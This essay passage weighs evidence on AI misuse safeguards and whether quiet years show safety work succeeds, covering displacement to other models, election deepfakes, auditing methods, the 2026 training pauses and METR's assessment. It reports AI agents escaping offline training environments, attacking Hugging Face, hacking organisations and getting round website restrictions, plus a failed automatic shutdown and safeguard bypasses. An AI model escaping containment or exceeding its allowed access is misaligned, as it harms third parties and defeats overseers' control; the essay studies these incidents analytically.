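Other users go to a competitor. When Claude would refuse a request, the virus researchers' platform sent it to a more permissive model, and the research continued. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people may use different models at different stages of an operation, so a ban by one company might remove only one of several tools. Graham told Congress in December 2025 that many models then available "could soon be able to conduct such an attack".

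Open-weight models are the hardest substitute to control because anyone can download one and run it privately, where no company can watch the conversations or ban the user. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that these models trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If the gap was about the same a year earlier, an open-weight model as good at hacking as the best closed models of September 2025 would have appeared around March or April 2026. The attackers could then have resumed similar work even if every AI company had shut them out. Representative Josh Brecheen, who co-chaired the hearing, had predicted that attackers would "find other ways to access this technology".

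A delay of six or seven months can still be valuable. If defenders use the best models to find and repair weaknesses during that time, attackers who get equally good models later will find fewer to exploit. The benefit can recur with each new generation of models while the gap lasts, but it depends on how fast organisations make the repairs, and many are slow.

Displacement can be a sign that a safeguard works, as when metal detectors led hostage-takers to switch from aircraft to other targets. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, by training its own model on Fable's answers. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, then turned to an older Claude and another American company's model, whose safeguards its staff thought were weaker. In another case, classifiers limited a bird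 flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic estimates gave mostly clerical help. Both users kept going but seem to have got less than they wanted.

Apart from one attempt at copying, none of the misuse in the September report involved Fable or the still more capable Mythos models. Stronger safeguards are one possible reason, and the Zhipu case supports this explanation. But most people also have no access to Mythos, and many attackers may find the older models good enough. Someone may also have misused Fable without being noticed, which a list of detected cases cannot rule out.

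### AI and the 2024 elections

The 2024 elections did not bring the flood of convincing AI fakes that many people had expected. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* had ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. There were some alarming cases, such as the January robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary.

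OpenAI estimated that in the month before the US election, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the main candidates and President Biden. That number is a poor proxy for serious misuse prevented, because many of the users probably wanted a joke or a birthday card, and one person could make dozens of requests.

Anyone ChatGPT refused could also use another tool. In August 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI released an image generator with few of ChatGPT's restrictions, and people quickly used it to make fake pictures of the candidates. Although this popular alternative was available for the last months of the campaign, fake images did not overwhelm the election. ChatGPT's refusals may have kept some out of circulation, but they are unlikely to be the main reason for that outcome.

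Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a better explanation in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024). They examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world, collected by the magazine *Wired*. Half were not meant to deceive. For each of the other 39, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project in which "cheap fakes", such as misleadingly edited or mislabelled pictures, were about seven times as common as AI-made ones.

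A safeguard that stops a forger from using AI prevents little if he can get the same result without it for a few hundred dollars. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that demand for misinformation matters more than supply, because people mostly share falsehoods that fit what they already believe.

Their evidence has limits. *Wired* could collect only the cases that somebody had noticed, so it would have missed a fake that fooled everyone. A few hundred dollars per item is cheap for one video but expensive for thousands of items. At $20 an article, human writers would have charged nearly $180,000 for the 8,913 articles on the French company's fake news sites. AI can therefore increase the volume of fake content. Those articles attracted hardly any readers, however, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about demand.

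In one of Anthropic's more recent election cases, a Turkish company used Claude to build a platform with about a thousand fake accounts for influencing Malaysian voters. The company's dashboards recorded millions of views, but Anthropic could not verify that figure and found no evidence that the material had spread to real communities. Russian state media used Claude on stories for Moldovan audiences, and a former editor spread false claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Across all its influence cases, Anthropic found the widest real reach where state media distributed the material. These outlets already had an audience and could have written the stories without Claude.

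The US midterms of November 2026 have so far provided little evidence about deception, because a month later nobody seems to have published a count like Kapoor and Narayanan's.

Chatbots can also mislead voters by mistake, for instance about when or where to vote. A threat report would never include these errors, because there is no malicious user to ban. These errors should be easier to measure than misuse, since testers can choose the questions and look up the right answers. But such a test would not show whether anyone missed a vote as a result.

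### What an auditor would need

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google choose the cases they publish, as the CIA chose its 20 examples. An outsider could instead draw 100 banned accounts at random and read the conversations to judge how dangerous each user was and how far they had got. If none of the 100 posed a serious danger, the rule of three would put the share of serious cases among all bans at no more than about 3%. The sample would also show how many legitimate security researchers and biologists the company had banned by mistake. Reading private conversations is intrusive, so the reviewers would need strict confidentiality rules.

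A sample of bans contains no information about users the company missed. To help fill that gap, companies could disclose every operation they learned about from someone else, and how long it had been running. Statisticians can estimate how many operations a company missed by comparing two independent searches, a method ecologists use to count fish. If a company found 60 operations on its own, and outside researchers found 20, including 12 the company already knew about, then the company caught 60% of the outsiders' cases. Its 60 operations would be perhaps 60% of a total of about 100, so it would have missed roughly 40. The true number is probably higher, because both searches are likely to find the most conspicuous operations.

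Outsiders could test the safeguards more directly by posing as criminals with harmless, simulated targets, as the undercover teams did at airports. They could record how many of these planted accounts the company caught and how long it took. Anthropic caught the espionage campaign within two weeks, but one case it chose to publish doesn't show how quickly it usually catches misuse.

Companies could also track the groups they ban and publish the share that reappear within three months on any company's services. They already exchange some information about attackers, and Anthropic noticed when the virus researchers' platform came back, so such tracking is sometimes possible. A low figure would not necessarily mean that the bans had worked, because companies cannot track users who switch to an open-weight model.

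Victims and governments have the best evidence of what a warning achieved. Few companies want to announce that spies have broken into their systems, but they could confidentially tell a government body such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency could then publish totals without naming anyone, including how many victims had already found the intruders when the AI company warned them, and how many would not have known without the warning.

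## Does the absence of an AI catastrophe show that safety work is succeeding?

Threat reports describe particular operations, but there are no comparable records of the disasters that AI companies fear most. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist has used AI to make a weapon that killed thousands, and no AI system has permanently escaped its developers' control. An AI catastrophe is therefore an unnamed non-event, like a third world war, and both supporters and critics of AI safety work point to its absence.

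### Two readings of the same quiet

Companies rarely say outright that they have prevented a catastrophe, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came fairly close in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Anthropic's founders believed that by building AI carefully and setting an example, they could make the overall risk lower than if the company did not exist. Amodei wrote that "our track record validates the overall strategy".

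Amodei's evidence is mostly about other companies' behaviour. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This is a proxy measure, since a practice can spread without preventing anything. Amodei also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", so he would have to subtract any danger the extra speed adds from the benefit he claims.

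Others count a pause as a success in itself. In the summer of 2026, after a wave of incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had asked them to do, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter. They asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic then announced training pauses, and a popular commentator who writes as Roon asked, "Pacing the frontier success story?" (Fortune, 2026).

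The letter may have helped. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two other reasons for its slowdown. Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The incidents that prompted the letter could have led OpenAI to pause even if no one had written it.

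David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He meant forecasts that one leading model would rapidly improve itself and leave its rivals far behind. This is a better argument than pointing out that no catastrophe has happened, because it compares a specific forecast with what happened. However, it refutes only forecasts that this would happen by mid-2025. Fifteen months later METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Sacks was right that no model had left its rivals far behind, and the leading American companies are still rarely more than a few months apart.

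Improve the News, a site that summarises opposing views, attributes a much broader version of this argument to sceptics, who it says believe that real machine-learning systems have "already disproven" the premises behind the case for a pause. That goes too far, because incidents have shown that one common premise is true, namely that AI agents may do serious things against their developers' wishes. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic has admitted that its own agents left a test environment and hacked three organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). These incidents do not show that a catastrophe is likely.

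### GPT-2 and the false alarm

Sceptics often bring up GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, when several of Anthropic's founders worked there. The June 2026 blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* says these founders worried about a model that "in hindsight seems quaint, not dangerous", but adds that they may be right this time.

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news, impersonation and spam. It called the decision an experiment. It released a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August. When it released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

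The staged release may have given people time to prepare, or there may have been little to prevent. In August 2019 two computer scientists from Brown University trained and released their own copy of the full model. For about two and a half months, anyone could download something close to what OpenAI was still withholding, and no flood of fake news followed. This suggests that withholding the original prevented little, although the period was short and few propagandists may have known about the copy.

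The sceptics therefore seem to be right that GPT-2 was not dangerous, but the warning was not necessarily false. OpenAI had said only that people might misuse the model, and it wanted to practise careful releases before they became necessary. The warning came early, and the harms it listed arrived with later models. For example, a French company used Claude to produce thousands of fake news articles, though hardly anyone read them. The warning also gave no date, which made it hard to prove wrong and therefore less useful.

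Too many false alarms give people a reason to discount the next one. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complains that some prominent people in 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme action without evidence to justify it, and says a backlash was inevitable. But the same people can have better evidence for a new warning than they had for an old one. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were largely about what a propagandist might do with it, while its warnings in 2026 followed real intrusions by OpenAI's own agents.

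### Four quiet years

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so chatbots have been widely used for just over four years. If the chance of an AI catastrophe was 5% a year, the probability of four years without one was 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If the chance was 0.5% a year, the probability was 98%. The likelihood ratio favours the lower risk by only 1.2 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 55%. The ratio would reach 20 to 1 only after about 65 years without a catastrophe.

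Even this small shift is no particular evidence that safety work is succeeding. As in the country that went ten years without an attack, the risk may be low because of the safeguards or because it was never high.

The calculation also treats 2023 and 2026 as equally risky, although each year's models can do things that the previous year's could not. Suppose instead that the yearly risk began at 0.1% and quadrupled each year, to 0.4%, 1.6% and 6.4%. The probability of getting through all four years without a catastrophe would be about 92%, and the risk in the fifth year would be about 26%. Four years without a catastrophe are less than 1.1 times as likely under a steady 0.5% risk as under this rising one.

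These figures are invented, but experience with old models does seem to be going out of date faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate implies that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace.

A sceptic can fairly object that this reasoning could be used to excuse any failed prediction, because people can always say the danger lies in the next model. Those who warn of a catastrophe could answer by saying in advance which AI abilities would make one likely and what they expect to see first.

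### When a company claims only precaution

Some AI companies do set thresholds of this kind. Anthropic acted on one in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. These included filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require them. It had ruled out that level of danger for earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4, so it activated the safeguards as a precaution.

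That decision can be right even if Opus 4 would never have helped anyone build a weapon. Because it might never have done so, the absence of an attack is not evidence that the safeguards stopped one. If the unprotected model had a 2% chance of enabling an attack, there was a 98% chance that the safeguards had no attack to prevent. They could still have been justified, because such an attack might kill many people.

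In August 2026, OpenAI thought its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its safety framework. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, it believed that Astra did. A model at that level, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Outside experts can test whether Astra can do this on systems built for the purpose, without waiting to see whether criminals do any damage. A positive result would establish that the threat is real, but not how many people would carry out a serious attack if Astra had no safeguards, or how many of them the safeguards stop.

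### The pauses of 2026

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent reached the public internet from a training environment that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI stopped that training run and, later the same week, announced that it was also pausing other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. The pause lasted until 1 October. The company explained that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). It said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company also expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged.

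This pause is easier to justify than most because it responded to a known fault. TechSpot reports that a second safeguard, the automatic shutdown, also failed. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that frontier training now has no live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI can check that figure with drills.

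The wider pause lasted about six days, and what it averted is much less clear. The agent had contacted a chatbot for help with a research question, which was far from catastrophic. If OpenAI had repaired the faults while its other runs continued, probably nothing terrible would have happened. The lasting benefit comes from the repairs, so the pause contributed to it only if OpenAI would otherwise have made them later or less thoroughly.

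No incident prompted Anthropic to delay training its next model. In September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he says the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He calls the delay "very substantial" for such a close race.

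The delay seems to postpone danger very little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

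The same group expects more from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and Anthropic will try 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people.

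| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

These are median forecasts with wide uncertainty, and they assume companies keep to the waiting period from one model to the next. The two sets of estimates also share a model, so their rough agreement doesn't independently confirm either one.

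Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the offer of 14 days was so inadequate it left him nearly speechless. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had already doubted that Anthropic's earlier call for a way to slow AI was genuine. He told Scientific American, for *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The six-week delay is some evidence against this, but weaker evidence if the company loses only a few days of progress.

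However, the estimate of two to three days leaves out the delay's main purpose. If six weeks of work make the next model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day they would have without it, but if Anthropic could have finished that work while the model was training, the delay added little. To judge this, outsiders would need to know what standard Anthropic set, how far short of it the company was in November, and whether it meets the standard in January, none of which they can learn from another winter without an incident.

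### Substitutes for a track record

Since waiting for a disaster is slow and dangerous, researchers measure parts of the problem directly. In a controlled trial, they give one group an AI model and another only the internet, then compare how well each group does a harmless task that resembles dangerous work. In Anthropic's tests before the release of Claude Opus 4, people with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet on written plans for acquiring a biological weapon.

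A trial in a real laboratory had a different result. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site asked 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks modelled on producing a virus. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it. A written plan may therefore be a poor measure of what a novice can do in a laboratory.

But the percentages correspond to only four people in one group and five in the other. If AI had really doubled the success rate, from 7% to 13%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about seven times in ten. The results are some evidence that the mid-2025 models used in the trial gave novices little help in the laboratory, but they cannot show what today's much better models would do.

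Outside tests of safeguards measure how much effort it takes to get past them. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. But for protections against biological misuse, the time its experts needed had risen from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. We could not have learned of this clear improvement from a year without an attack. Whether seven hours is enough depends on how skilled and patient real attackers are, and on whether the company notices them while they are trying.

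Incident reports show what can go wrong, as near misses do elsewhere. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months, and disclosed further cases nine days later. These reports are a poor guide to how often things go wrong, because OpenAI decides what to publish. An outside evaluator, Transluce, reported an attempt to break into a US Department of Education website by agents that appeared to be OpenAI's, though the company had not confirmed this. The Australian authorities learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had got round restrictions on a government website in June. A rise in the number of reports could mean worse models, more use of agents or more honest companies. Companies could remove the effect of growing use by publishing the number of incidents per million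 tasks.

OpenAI now also wants structured safety documentation before it continues any large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity nobody has dealt with before.

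The September incident shows why safety cases are useful even when they are wrong. OpenAI had written down two assumptions: the model could not reach the live internet, and monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the first, while the second held up. If the company had argued only that nothing terrible had happened so far, the same incident would have left its argument intact. A written safety case can still fail because of an assumption nobody thought to include.

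Training experiments can test whether a safety method changes a model's behaviour. For *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models with different methods and tested how they behaved in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases much like those in the test improved the scores, but the improvement did not carry over to separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Someone who saw only the test scores could have greatly overestimated the first method. A company that cites a better safety score should therefore also say how closely the training resembled the test.

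### Evidence the public cannot see

Some of the best evidence is confidential. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a good test of how much outsiders can learn from such evidence. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

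METR estimated that the rate of progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the removals. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers can see the conclusions and a table of which important evidence METR could and could not discuss, but they cannot check most of the reasoning.

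Forecasters have relied on the result anyway. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect that a company will be able to replace its human researchers with AI in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before METR's report, even the forecaster among them who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

METR's assessments are more credible if it would have published an unwelcome result, and it did publish one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

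*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains part of the disagreement. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Leaving that possibility out of the public report made the acceleration sound safely below two, much as the NSA's programmes sounded more successful when hedges disappeared from its claims.

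METR's agreement that the risk was low is more believable because it was willing to say this. If METR is right, the absence of a catastrophe from automated research up to July needs little explanation.

METR is in a weaker position than the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has a legal right to see secret files. METR worked at Anthropic with the company's permission, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier AI company to admit such evaluators, which would reduce this problem.

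Redactions could also expire. Anthropic gave competition as the reason for them, and Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Much of the hidden evidence should therefore lose its commercial value within a year or two, and METR could then publish it. That might not settle the argument, because METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about it. But other researchers could at least check whether METR's conclusions were reasonable.
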